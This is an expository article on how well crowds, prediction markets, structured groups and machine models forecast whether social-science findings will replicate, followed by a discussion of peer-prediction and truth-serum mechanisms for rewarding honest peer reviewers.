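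Experienced participants and beginners both did better than chance on most measures, but this was easy because 19 of the 29 claims replicated. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have classified 66% correctly, about as many as the groups did after discussion. The average forecasts, 65% for experienced participants and 69% for beginners, were close to the actual replication rate, but participants were poor at predicting which claims would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners, and neither was statistically significant.

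The kind of replication may have affected accuracy. Participants had to imagine a team repeating the study with new data, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing data from another source. Two groups of each type judged each of the 16 claims tested with new data. Experienced groups were correct in 23 of 32 verdicts (72%) and beginner groups in 20 of 32 (63%).

A separate team forecast the same claims with surveys and a prediction market. Their participants resembled the experienced set, with an average of 37 people per claim in the surveys and 16 in the market. The team set each starting price from the original study's p-value alone, at 0.80 for p-values of 0.001 or less, 0.40 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.30 for higher ones.

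| Forecast | Classified correctly | Accuracy score | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price, from the p-value alone | 76% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Final market price | 69% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Average of all survey answers | 72% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Average of the five top-ranked survey forecasters | 76% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Experienced IDEA groups, after discussion | 64% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Beginner IDEA groups, after discussion | 66% | 0.54 | 0.18 |

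The market and surveys look better than the IDEA groups, but they pooled more people per forecast, since each IDEA group had only four to six members. The correlations are also of slightly different types, and with 29 claims, a gap of seven percentage points is only two claims. A crude rule based on one number from the original paper did at least as well as the traders, who started from prices set by that rule. The rule classified 22 claims correctly, and the traders finished with 20. Marcoci and colleagues say that both the groups and the market performed worse than they had expected and worse than would be desirable in practice.

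### What the second round changed

Discussion affected beginners more than experienced participants. Beginners' estimates moved about 5 percentage points further, and more often in the right direction. Their ranges narrowed from 31 points to 29, while experienced participants' ranges stayed at about 32. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that each beginner may have known too little to judge a claim alone and gained from the others, whereas experienced participants trusted their own knowledge or habits.

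The beginners became slightly more optimistic overall, which may explain their improvement. Most of the claims replicated, so a general rise in their estimates would have corrected more answers than it spoiled. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to discussion. The changes were also small at group level, where beginner groups gained about four correct verdicts out of 58 and experienced groups lost about three.

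### When to let judges talk

Discussion helps most when people hold different relevant information. One reviewer may have spotted that a sample was tiny, while another knows that a similar study failed. If everyone has read and understood the same page, they have nothing to pass on. One of the studies Rowe and Wright counted found no benefit from Delphi, which they attribute to its panellists all having the same information.

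Panellists also need to know enough to recognise a good argument. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, separate panels of naval personnel and computing company staff answered factual questions. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. People who are guessing have no reason to keep a good first answer, so they move towards an average of other people's guesses.

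Discussion makes reviewers' errors less independent. Suppose five reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and discussion raises this to 0.6 because everyone adopts the most confident member's view of the paper. By the formula for correlated errors, the variance of their average rises from 44% to 68% of a single reviewer's. Discussion would have to reduce each reviewer's own error variance by about 35% for the average to be as accurate as before. It might do so if it corrects a serious misreading, but not if reviewers only learn that a senior colleague liked the paper.

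Discussion is also riskier when the first answers are good. Dalkey found that when a group's first median was very close to the truth, revision usually moved it away. An organiser rarely knows which questions have good first answers, but can record every private estimate before the discussion starts and ask people to give a reason for each change. If the outcomes become known, the organiser can then score both rounds.

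## Can crowds tell which published findings will replicate?

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* had only 29 outcomes to score, too few to settle whether crowds can judge research. Since 2012, researchers have gathered many more forecasts alongside large projects that repeat published studies.

### How a replication market works

In a replication market, people trade contracts on whether a repeated study will succeed. A contract pays one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, and the organiser later exchanges tokens for money. If a contract costs 0.50 tokens and a trader thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating, the trader's expected profit from buying it is 0.20 tokens. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price tends to settle where traders as a group no longer expect to profit from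 trading. Observers can then treat the price as a rough probability that the finding will replicate. It is rough because a trader who stakes a lot moves the price more than a cautious one with the same information.

Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, trace the idea of betting on scientific results to a 1995 paper by Robin Hanson, "Could gambling save science?" Hanson also devised the tool that makes small markets workable. With a few dozen traders spread over many contracts, a buyer might wait days for a seller. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the price depends on *s*, the number of contracts the program has sold minus the number it has bought back:

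price = 2^(*s*/*b*) / (2^(*s*/*b*) + 1).

The organiser sets *b*, which controls how many contracts it takes to move the price. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a market with *b* = 100 in which each trader started with 100 points. With those settings, a market on a single finding would open with *s* at 0 and the price at 0.50. A trader who thinks the finding has a two-in-three chance of replicating buys 100 contracts, which raises the price to 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Because the price climbs during the purchase, the contracts cost 58.5 points in total. If the finding replicates, they pay 100 points, for a profit of 41.5; otherwise, the trader loses the 58.5.

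The trader could also have stopped sooner or gone further.

| Price after the trade | Profit if it replicates | Loss if it fails | Expected profit at a belief of two in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 26.3 | 32.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.67 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.75 | 58.5 | 100.0 | 5.7 |

A trader's expected profit is highest when they move the price exactly to their own belief, so the rule is proper in the same sense as the Brier score. The organiser funds these profits but can't lose more than 100 points on any one finding. A larger *b* raises that limit and makes the price harder for one person to move. But a trader with 100 points and twenty findings to bet on has to ration those points, so prices may stop short of what traders believe.

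Organisers of prediction markets usually survey the participants first, asking how likely each finding is to replicate, and average the answers. This takes little extra work and gives them a forecast to compare with the market's. The survey may be more accurate than it would be on its own, though, because people who know they are about to bet could think harder about their answers. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, recommend randomising the order of the survey and the market to test this.

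### The first 103 findings

Anna Dreber and co-authors published the first of these tests in 2015. They ran markets on 44 psychology findings in two batches, with about 45 traders in each. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that, of the 41 findings with results by then, the markets correctly predicted about 71% and the average survey answer about 58%. A prediction counted as correct if it was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that didn't.

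Gordon and colleagues later pooled those markets with three more projects. Their data cover 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers on 103 findings.

| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
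| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

Overall the crowds clearly did better than chance, but results varied a great deal between projects. In economics, someone who answered "yes" to everything would also have been right 61% of the time. In the first psychology project, someone who always answered "no" would have been right 63% of the time, more often than the survey. The crowds did best in the Social Science Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Its samples were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size, so it would have missed fewer real effects. That may have made its outcomes easier to predict, though with 21 findings luck could also explain much of the difference.

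The markets' lead over the surveys, 73% against 66%, could still be luck. The counts in the pooled data imply that the two methods gave different predictions for only 11 findings, and the market was right about nine of them. The Brier scores in Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer's *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys* are also close, at 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys.

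A better way of averaging the survey answers might close the gap with the market. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer found that people whose answers varied more from one finding to the next were more accurate. Averaging only the quarter of participants whose answers varied most gave 76% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.181, better than the market. The selection doesn't use the outcomes, so an organiser could apply it in advance. But the researchers found and tested the method on the same data, so it needs testing on new data.

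Traders were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but 49% did. As a result, predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail to replicate, 28 failed (90%), while 47 of the 72 predicted to replicate did so (65%). Some of the unexpected failures may have been real effects that the replications missed, since sample sizes in the two earliest projects were based on the original effect sizes, which are often inflated.

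The markets' forecasts also improved quickly, with about 65% of the total reduction in error coming in the first hour of trading and 90% within a week. After that, prices mostly fluctuated without becoming more accurate. Someone who wants forecasts for hundreds of papers could probably close each market after a few days without losing much accuracy.

### The SCORE programme

The SCORE programme tried to use crowds to predict whether findings from about 3,000 social science papers would replicate. Two teams made separate forecasts. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, and repliCATS used small groups following the IDEA protocol.

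Before asking about single claims, the Replication Markets team asked what share of all SCORE claims would replicate. The 226 people who answered the survey in August 2019 said 49% on average. Seven years later, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that 49% of papers replicated, or 55% when each claim is counted separately. The survey estimate was more accurate than any crowd has achieved by adding up its forecasts for single findings, but earlier projects had already shown that about half of findings replicate, so respondents could have based their guesses on those results.

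The same people were less successful at predicting how replication rates would vary by discipline and year. They expected 58% of economics claims to replicate but only 42% in both psychology and education, and they expected the rate to rise from 43% for papers published in 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those published in 2017 and 2018. SCORE found no statistically significant difference between disciplines or years, although with 164 papers it could have missed a modest one.

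Mody and 33 co-authors report the results for single claims in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. They tested both teams on 37 independent, high-powered replications.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Classified correctly, median | 73% | 68% |
| Classified correctly, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |

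The two methods tied on AUC. Their median classification scores correspond to 27 and 25 correct out of 37 claims. With so few claims, the higher score of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 57% and 85%.

The press release from the Center for Open Science gives different success rates "by best performing metric", 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. These match the tops of the two ranges in the table but appear to be swapped, since the range for the markets ends at 76% and the one for repliCATS at 78%. The ranges probably arise because each team had several ways of combining its forecasts, with 38 in the *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset alone. Nobody could have known beforehand which method would do best on these 37 claims, so the medians are a better guide to what an organiser should expect.

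repliCATS had done better in its pilot, where five groups classified 84% of 25 claims correctly. Those claims had already been through published replications. The researchers left out ten that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but the participants were on their way to a conference about improving psychology and could easily have half-remembered some results. The lower SCORE figure comes from claims whose outcomes nobody knew, which makes it the more trustworthy of the two.

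### Twenty-eight classic findings

In a study by Chandrashekar and colleagues, students at the University of Hong Kong repeated 28 well-known experiments on social psychology and decision making, which had a median of more than 1,000 citations. Traders received $50 to bet with, and 64 people took part in the first round and 50 in the second.

Of the 28 findings, 16 (57%) replicated. The average market price was 0.70 and the average survey answer was 65%. Both methods predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%), compared with 16 for predicting that every finding would replicate. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24. Forecasting 57% for every finding would have scored 0.245, so the survey was barely more accurate than using the overall replication rate.

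The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.08 for the 12 findings in the first round and 0.56 for the 16 in the second, but a difference this large could arise by chance in samples this small. Eight of the findings were also harder to forecast than usual because success depended on several results at once.

Chandrashekar and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they advise readers to combine their results with those of similar studies. Adding their 18 correct verdicts to the 75 from the pooled analysis and the 27 from SCORE gives 120 out of 168, or 71%. This is probably the best single estimate of how often replication markets in the social sciences end on the correct side of 50%.

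### Where crowds failed

Markets have done worse when there was no earlier result to judge. Viganola and colleagues asked 39 traders about 22 hypotheses tested in a new online experiment on what motivates groups to innovate. The hypotheses came from established theories, but nobody had tested them with this design. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times more likely under it than under the alternative.

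The market and the survey each predicted 11 of the 22 results correctly, the same as expected from tossing a coin. Only six hypotheses passed, so a person who answered "no" every time would have been correct on 16. The average market price was 0.58.

The traders did badly mostly because they were too optimistic. The published prices give an AUC of about 0.70, which suggests the traders had some idea which hypotheses were more likely to pass, but with only six successes this figure is very uncertain. Viganola and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between final prices and outcomes. They also point out that people forecasting replications can look at the original p-value, while these traders had nothing comparable. Funders are usually in the same position as these traders, because they judge studies that nobody has done yet.

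Forecasts were even less accurate in cancer biology. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* asked 138 experts about six replications of mouse experiments. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five replications with results found one. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, only 20% of the experts' forecasts of significance were on the correct side of 50%. In the first of the two surveys, the figure was 30% for experts and 24% for a group of trainees. The experts' mean Brier score for forecasts of significance was 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50% (lower is better).

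Averaging could not have helped here, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction. More confident experts did worse. But because all five replications failed, there were no successes to compare, so we can't tell whether the experts could distinguish good studies from bad ones. Critics also disputed the replications, two of which gave results that were hard to interpret. The experts may have overrated the original findings or underestimated how difficult it is for another laboratory to repeat a mouse experiment.

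### Do crowds beat a simple rule?

A forecaster who knows nothing about psychology can still use a finding's p-value to predict whether it will replicate. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Small p-values tend to come from studies with large samples or strong effects, which are more likely to replicate.

*Predicting Replication Outcomes* turned this into a rule that predicts success when the p-value is below 0.005 and failure otherwise. On the same 103 findings, the rule was right 74 times and the markets 75 times.

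| | Market | p-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 75 of 103 (73%) | 74 of 103 (72%) |
| Right when predicting failure | 28 of 31 (90%) | 39 of 54 (72%) |
| Right when predicting success | 47 of 72 (65%) | 35 of 49 (71%) |

A rule that takes a few seconds to apply was therefore right as often as two weeks of trading by dozens of researchers. Its prediction of the overall replication rate, 48%, was also much more accurate than the market's. However, the market's predictions of failure were more dependable, and a price contains more detail than a yes or no. Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer found that a statistical model using prices fitted the outcomes better than one using p-values grouped into three bands.

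The model that used both the closing price and the original p-value fitted best, and it shows how an organiser could improve on the raw price. For a finding that closed at 0.63, the model's coefficients give an estimated chance of replication of about 71% if the original p-value was below 0.001, and about 40% if it was above 0.01. Traders could see the p-values but evidently did not give them enough weight.

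The forecasts were also too high. Under the model based on price alone, a finding priced at 0.50 had about a 31% chance of replicating, one at 0.63 had an even chance, and one at 0.80 had about a 74% chance. These estimates come from the first four projects, and a new project with a different replication rate would need its own correction.

People can use information beyond the p-value to judge whether a finding will replicate. In the repliCATS pilot, the more accurate participants more often mentioned effect size and the reputation of the research field, and people who considered a wider range of reasons did better. Knowledge of related studies should help too, but traders don't always have it. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* describes a classic finding that asking people about marriage changes how they then rate their whole lives. A 2005 review of many such studies had already concluded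 that the original result was unusual and the real effect much smaller. Traders still gave the finding a 72% chance of replicating, and it did not replicate.

The rule needs an exact p-value, which some of the 28 classic papers did not report, and it cannot be used for new hypotheses. If journals or funders began to reward p-values below 0.005, researchers would have a reason to look for analyses that produced them, and the rule would probably become less accurate.

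### Machine predictors

Even a simple survey takes too much time to run on every published paper. The Center for Open Science cites estimates that annual scientific output grew from just under 4 million publications in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024. Software could score all of these publications if it were accurate enough.

Early results looked promising. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) trained a model on basic features such as sample size, effect size and whether the finding was a simple effect or an interaction between two variables. The model classified 70% of replications correctly, with an AUC of 0.77. On replications it had not seen, it classified 71% correctly, with an AUC of 0.73, which is about as good as a prediction market.

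SCORE's machine teams could not repeat this. They built three systems called MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets, the last of which uses programs as traders. Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems roughly matched the spread of human judgements but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say, and had few replication results to train them on. A system trained this way can learn how optimistic people are in general without learning what makes a particular claim reliable.

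The Center for Open Science's later competition gave teams real outcomes to train on. Its first round went almost as badly, since the claims that teams rated in the top fifth replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth. The organisers then released the first-round outcomes, and the models did much better in round two. Both rounds used SCORE claims, so teams in round two were tested on studies very like the ones they had trained on. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the models did less well in round three, which moved to studies of health behaviour. The results for all three rounds count only each team's best model, which the organisers picked after the outcomes were known.

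The Center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them. Human forecasts have also had mixed results by that standard. The markets in the pooled analysis scored 0.192 and the market on classic findings scored 0.22, though they covered different claims.

Most of this evidence comes from systems that are old by AI standards. SCORE's forecasting ran from 2019 to 2022, before today's language models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. According to its title, these models can predict the results of social science experiments. Predicting what an experiment will find is close to predicting whether it will replicate, so the next round of competitions may well produce different results.

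### Mixing people and programs

Programs can also trade alongside people. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tried this in April 2023 with 97 researchers and 30 SCORE claims from six fields. They trained the programs on 402 earlier replications. Each program represented one past study and bought contracts when a new paper resembled that study. The markets ran for 12 hours, and the researchers had $25 to spend on each claim.

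Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets usually matched or beat program-only markets. The markets' closing prices give little support for this. The program-only markets closed above 0.60 on every claim, so they predicted 30 successes and were right about the 17 that replicated. The hybrid markets were right about 16. Brier scores from the same prices are 0.249 for the program-only markets and 0.246 for the hybrids, both practically equal to the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

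For 15 of the claims, a market with only people had a Brier score of 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the hybrid markets. Chakravorti and colleagues also rank the markets within each field, but with five claims per field, those rankings could easily change in a second trial. The programs may have made the hybrid markets less accurate by trading so much, since each had $500, twenty times as much as a person. Some bought only "will not replicate" contracts, but the programs' combined price leaned towards "yes" on every claim. Chakravorti and colleagues tuned the market to balance people and programs, but combining them works only if both contribute information, and these programs had very little.

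### What such forecasts are good for

Forecasts that are right 71% of the time can't replace replications. When the Replication Markets team was recruiting, a commenter on *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) complained that most researchers dislike doing replications and were looking for a substitute. The forecasts can help to decide which studies to replicate first, though the best choice depends on what the organiser wants.

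An organiser who wants to find unreliable results should start with the lowest-priced findings. In the pooled data, repeating the 31 findings that traders expected to fail would have turned up 28 failures, compared with about 16 from 31 chosen at random. If the aim is to learn as much as possible, the organiser should choose the findings whose outcome is most uncertain, because a result the crowd already expected adds little information. Prices overstate the chance of replication, so the most uncertain findings are those priced around 0.63 rather than 0.50.

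In the study summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments*, social scientists used a market to bet on 41 online experiments, and the final prices helped determine which 26 the research team repeated. The Center says the results suggest such a market could help scientists identify findings likely to replicate.

A low market price also gives readers good reason to hold off relying on a finding, but a high price is much weaker reassurance. In the pooled data, a finding picked at random had a 49% chance of replicating, and that rose only to 65% when the market expected success. An official who based a policy on such a finding would still face about a one-in-three chance that it wouldn't replicate.

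An actual replication can move opinion much further. Suppose a claimed effect has a 50% chance of being real, and a new study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. If there is no effect, the study has a 2.5% chance of finding one in the expected direction by luck. A success raises the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 97%, and a failure lowers it to 9%.

Those figures hold only if the real effect is as large as the original study reported, and in SCORE the typical replication found an effect less than half that size. If the real effect is half as large, a replication with the same sample size would detect it only about 37% of the time. A success would still raise the probability to 94%, but a failure would lower it only to 39%. The remedy is a larger sample, as in the Social Science Replication Project.

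A market can't be improved in the same way. Its forecast can at best match what the replication would find, and adding traders doesn't help once traders have pooled what they know. The replication also measures the size of the effect, which people need to know when choosing a treatment or policy. A contract on whether the replication succeeds doesn't provide that information.

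## How can honest judgements be rewarded when no outcome will settle them?

Replication markets pay traders once a replication is finished, but nobody will repeat most published studies, and no experiment can show whether a rejected proposal deserved funding. An organiser can still reward reviewers through peer prediction, which compares their reports with one another. In theory, this gives reviewers a reason to read carefully and say what they think, but they can often agree without doing either.

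### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows that this fails when people expect one verdict in advance. Applied to papers, its example has equal numbers of good and bad papers, and reviewers like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A reviewer who dislikes a paper can infer that it is probably bad, but because reviewers like many bad papers too, there is still a 54% chance that a colleague likes it. If the colleague reports honestly, reporting "like" earns the payment 54% of the time, while the honest report earns it only 46% of the time. If all reviewers choose the report more likely to be paid, the editor receives only positive verdicts.

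In a selective competition, the same scheme discourages praise. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and reviewers like 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes a proposal should expect a colleague to like it only 41% of the time. Reporting "dislike" is therefore more likely to earn the reward, and the funder never learns which proposals reviewers liked.

### Scoring a verdict as a forecast

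Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser propose treating each reviewer's verdict as a forecast of another reviewer's verdict. The first reviewer reports only "like" or "dislike". From that report, the organiser works out how likely the second reviewer is to like the paper, then scores this forecast against the second reviewer's actual report.

Suppose half of all papers are good, and a reviewer likes a good one with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 papers, the reviewer likes 40 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones. A paper the reviewer liked is therefore good with probability 40/55, or 0.73, and a colleague will like it with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.66. For a paper the reviewer disliked, the same calculation gives 0.41.

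The organiser now pays 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. The table shows what a reviewer can expect to earn if the colleague is honest.

| Reviewer's real opinion | Reports "like" | Reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the paper | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Disliked the paper | 0.69 | 0.76 |

In both cases, an honest report has a higher expected reward than a false one, and honest reports earn about 0.77 on average. The same is true in the example where rewarding plain agreement failed. A reviewer there who disliked the paper expects 0.75 from an honest report and 0.72 from a false one, because the forecasts already account for reviewers liking most papers.

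Getting reviewers to read the paper costs more. In the worked case, a reviewer who reports "like" without reading anything expects 0.74 points, and reading adds only about 0.03. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the payments by a constant until reading is worthwhile. To cover $100 worth of effort, the organiser would need to pay about $3,500 per point. A flat deduction can reduce the cost, but if no reviewer may lose money, honest reviewers would still receive about $730 per review on average. A single payment could range from nothing to about $1,140, depending partly on one other reviewer's opinion.

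These figures may be realistic for a large conference, since the two reviewers' verdicts in the example have a correlation of 0.25, within the range that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for first-round scores at ICLR. Scoring each reviewer against several colleagues would make the rewards less erratic, and an organiser could give points or privileges instead of cash.

### When everybody says "good"

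Honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that a reviewer who expects everyone else to be honest can't gain by lying. But there are other equilibria. If all reviewers report "like" whatever they think, each report counts as a forecast of 0.66 that the colleague will report "like", and the colleague always does. Everyone then earns 0.89, more than the 0.77 for honesty, without having to read anything. A reviewer who alone reported "dislike" would earn only 0.65. Even a group that always reports "dislike" does better than an honest one, earning 0.83.

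*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why there is always an equilibrium in which reviewers' reports don't depend on what they found in the paper. If everyone else reports this way, a reviewer has no reason to report what they found.

One repair is to compare agreement across several papers. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this approach in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016. The organiser pays reviewers for agreeing on a paper they share, minus the agreement to expect by chance given their verdicts on other papers:

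reward = (1 if the verdicts match, otherwise 0) − Σ *F*₁(*s*)*F*₂(*s*).

Here *F*₁(*s*) is the share of the first reviewer's other papers that got verdict *s*, *F*₂(*s*) is the same share for the second reviewer, and the sum covers all possible verdicts. In the worked case, honest reviewers agree on 63% of papers. Each likes 55% of papers, so by chance they would agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%. Honest reviewers therefore earn 0.125 on average. Reviewers who always report "like" earn nothing, because they agree every time but would also do so by chance.

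Most journals and conferences use more than two grades, so requiring an exact match would count "accept" and "weak accept" as a disagreement. Shnayder and colleagues' version, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two different grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

These mechanisms assume that papers come from one common pool and that reviewers approach each paper in the same way. They also need reviewers to judge enough papers for the shares to be informative. If a reviewer has only three papers, the share is calculated from the other two and can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

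### Agreeing on a cheap signal

Comparing several papers stops reviewers from profiting by giving every paper the same verdict. They can still profit by agreeing on something that varies between papers but takes no effort to see, such as the author's fame. Suppose half the papers have a famous author, and all reviewers report "like" for those and "dislike" for the rest. They always agree, although chance alone would make them agree only half the time.

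| What reviewers do | Plain agreement | Forecast score | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and report honestly | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.125 |
| Always report "like" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Report "like" if the author is famous | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Judging by fame earns four times as much as honest reading, even under the repaired rule. Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty is the most rewarding equilibrium if the organiser has only the reviewers' reports and doesn't know in advance how the reviewers' information is distributed. Quality and fame both make reports agree, and the organiser can't tell from the reports which one the reviewers were responding to.

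Reviewers can settle on the same superficial signals without conspiring, as long as they suspect that their colleagues are skimming too. Hiding authors' names removes one of these signals, but length, formatting and grammar remain. Reviewers who paste a paper into the same AI model and copy its verdict would also agree very reliably, whether or not the model is right.

An organiser can make it less profitable for reviewers to rely on signals that take little effort by checking a random sample of reviews against a trusted evaluator's. Once such checks exist, peer prediction may add little. Gao and colleagues prove that paying reviewers for agreement with the evaluator on checked items, and a flat fee otherwise, gives stronger incentives with fewer checks than the peer-prediction mechanisms they examined.

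### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a different way to remove the bias towards expected answers. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. The scores favour answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For each answer, this part of the score is

log(actual share of people giving the answer / predicted share).

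People also earn points for accurate predictions.

The earlier example helps explain why this score rewards honesty. A reviewer who liked the paper expects 66% of the others to like it, but knows that anyone who disliked it will predict only 41%, so the average prediction should be about 58%. From this reviewer's point of view, "like" will probably be more common than predicted. A reviewer who disliked the paper expects 59% of the others to dislike it and an average prediction of about 48% for "dislike", so "dislike" looks like the better answer. The score uses the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do.

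The same idea can pick out the right answer when the majority is wrong. Suppose 100 reviewers check a proof. 40 of them find a subtle error and the other 60 call the proof sound, so a majority vote would approve it. Those who found the error know it is easy to miss, and predict that 35% of reviewers will report one. The rest predict 10%. The average prediction is 20%, but 40% actually report an error, so "flawed" is the surprisingly popular answer.

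Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested this rule in 2017 on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It does well on questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. None of the questions was about whether a piece of research was sound.

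The rule relies on well-informed people knowing what others are likely to think, and it can fail when a group is larger than people realise. Suppose 30% of reviewers belong to a school that approves of a faulty method, but reviewers predict on average that only 15% will approve. Approval is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it even though the method is faulty. A faction could also produce this result on purpose by approving a paper while predicting that few others will.

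The number of participants required is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues note that the original truth serum needs an unlimited number of participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium. Later versions can work with as few as three people, but their participants can also agree on a signal that takes little effort to obtain.

### Tests with people

Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

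In one of the favourable studies, from 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable practices in their own work. They told one group that honest answers, as measured by the truth serum, would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% in the control group. More admissions probably mean more honesty, since few people would falsely confess to fraud. But the psychologists had to trust that honesty would increase the donation, so the promise may have influenced their answers more than the scoring formula did.

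In the 2014 study that found collusion, Gao and other colleagues had people play a repeated online game with peer-prediction payments. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most players who received no such payments told the truth. Honest reporting took no extra work in this game, so the result doesn't show what would happen if reviewers would be careless without payment. It does suggest that paying reviewers for agreement could make matters worse when they are already honest.

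### What peer review would need

Miller and colleagues intended their method partly for peer review, and they discuss several conditions for using it there. The organiser needs enough past reviews to estimate how often reviewers like good and bad papers, and reviewers have to trust those estimates. Reviewers have to submit their scored reports before any discussion. Choosing each reviewer's partner at random, after the reports are submitted, makes collusion harder.

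Reviewers must also have no private information about how their partner will react. An economist on a mixed panel may know that computer scientists will love a proposal that economists find weak. If the economist's partner is a computer scientist, an honest "dislike" would imply too low a chance that the partner likes the proposal, and the economist might score better by reporting "like". Miller and colleagues suggest asking panellists to rate a proposal separately from the viewpoint of each discipline, so that they can report everything they know. In a small field, reviewers can often guess who else is on the panel, so it would be hard to collect everything they know about how a partner will react.

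Peer prediction rewards only opinions that others are likely to share. At NeurIPS 2014, about half the variance in scores, after correcting for leniency, came from reviewers' particular opinions of papers. Some of those opinions may have been valuable, for example if one reviewer noticed a flaw that nobody else could have found. The truth serum can reward an unusual answer, but only if the answer is more common than people predicted.

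Several proposals would reward reviewers with credits they could use to submit their own papers. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, suggest measuring review quality by combining authors' ratings, consistency with the meta-reviewer, and how specific the reviews are. They also recommend evaluating a form of peer prediction as a main measure. They plan to simulate the system before trying it at a workshop, and they list review rings and shallow reviews among the threats. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) warns that authors who rate reviews may retaliate against fair but negative ones, and that reviewers might exaggerate a paper's strengths to improve their ratings. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that rewards for effort can also disadvantage people with little time or experience of the task.

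### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors know more about their papers than reviewers do, but they have a reason to exaggerate. Many researchers submit several papers at once to machine-learning conferences, so a conference can ask them to rank their own papers. Ranking limits exaggeration because an author can claim that every paper deserves a 10 but can't rank them all first.

*A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) builds on this with the isotonic mechanism. An author ranks their papers before seeing any reviews. The organiser then changes the review scores as little as possible to make them fit the ranking. If *y* is a paper's review score and *r* its adjusted score, the organiser minimises the sum of (*y* − *r*)² over the author's papers, while ensuring that no paper's adjusted score is below that of a paper the author ranked lower.

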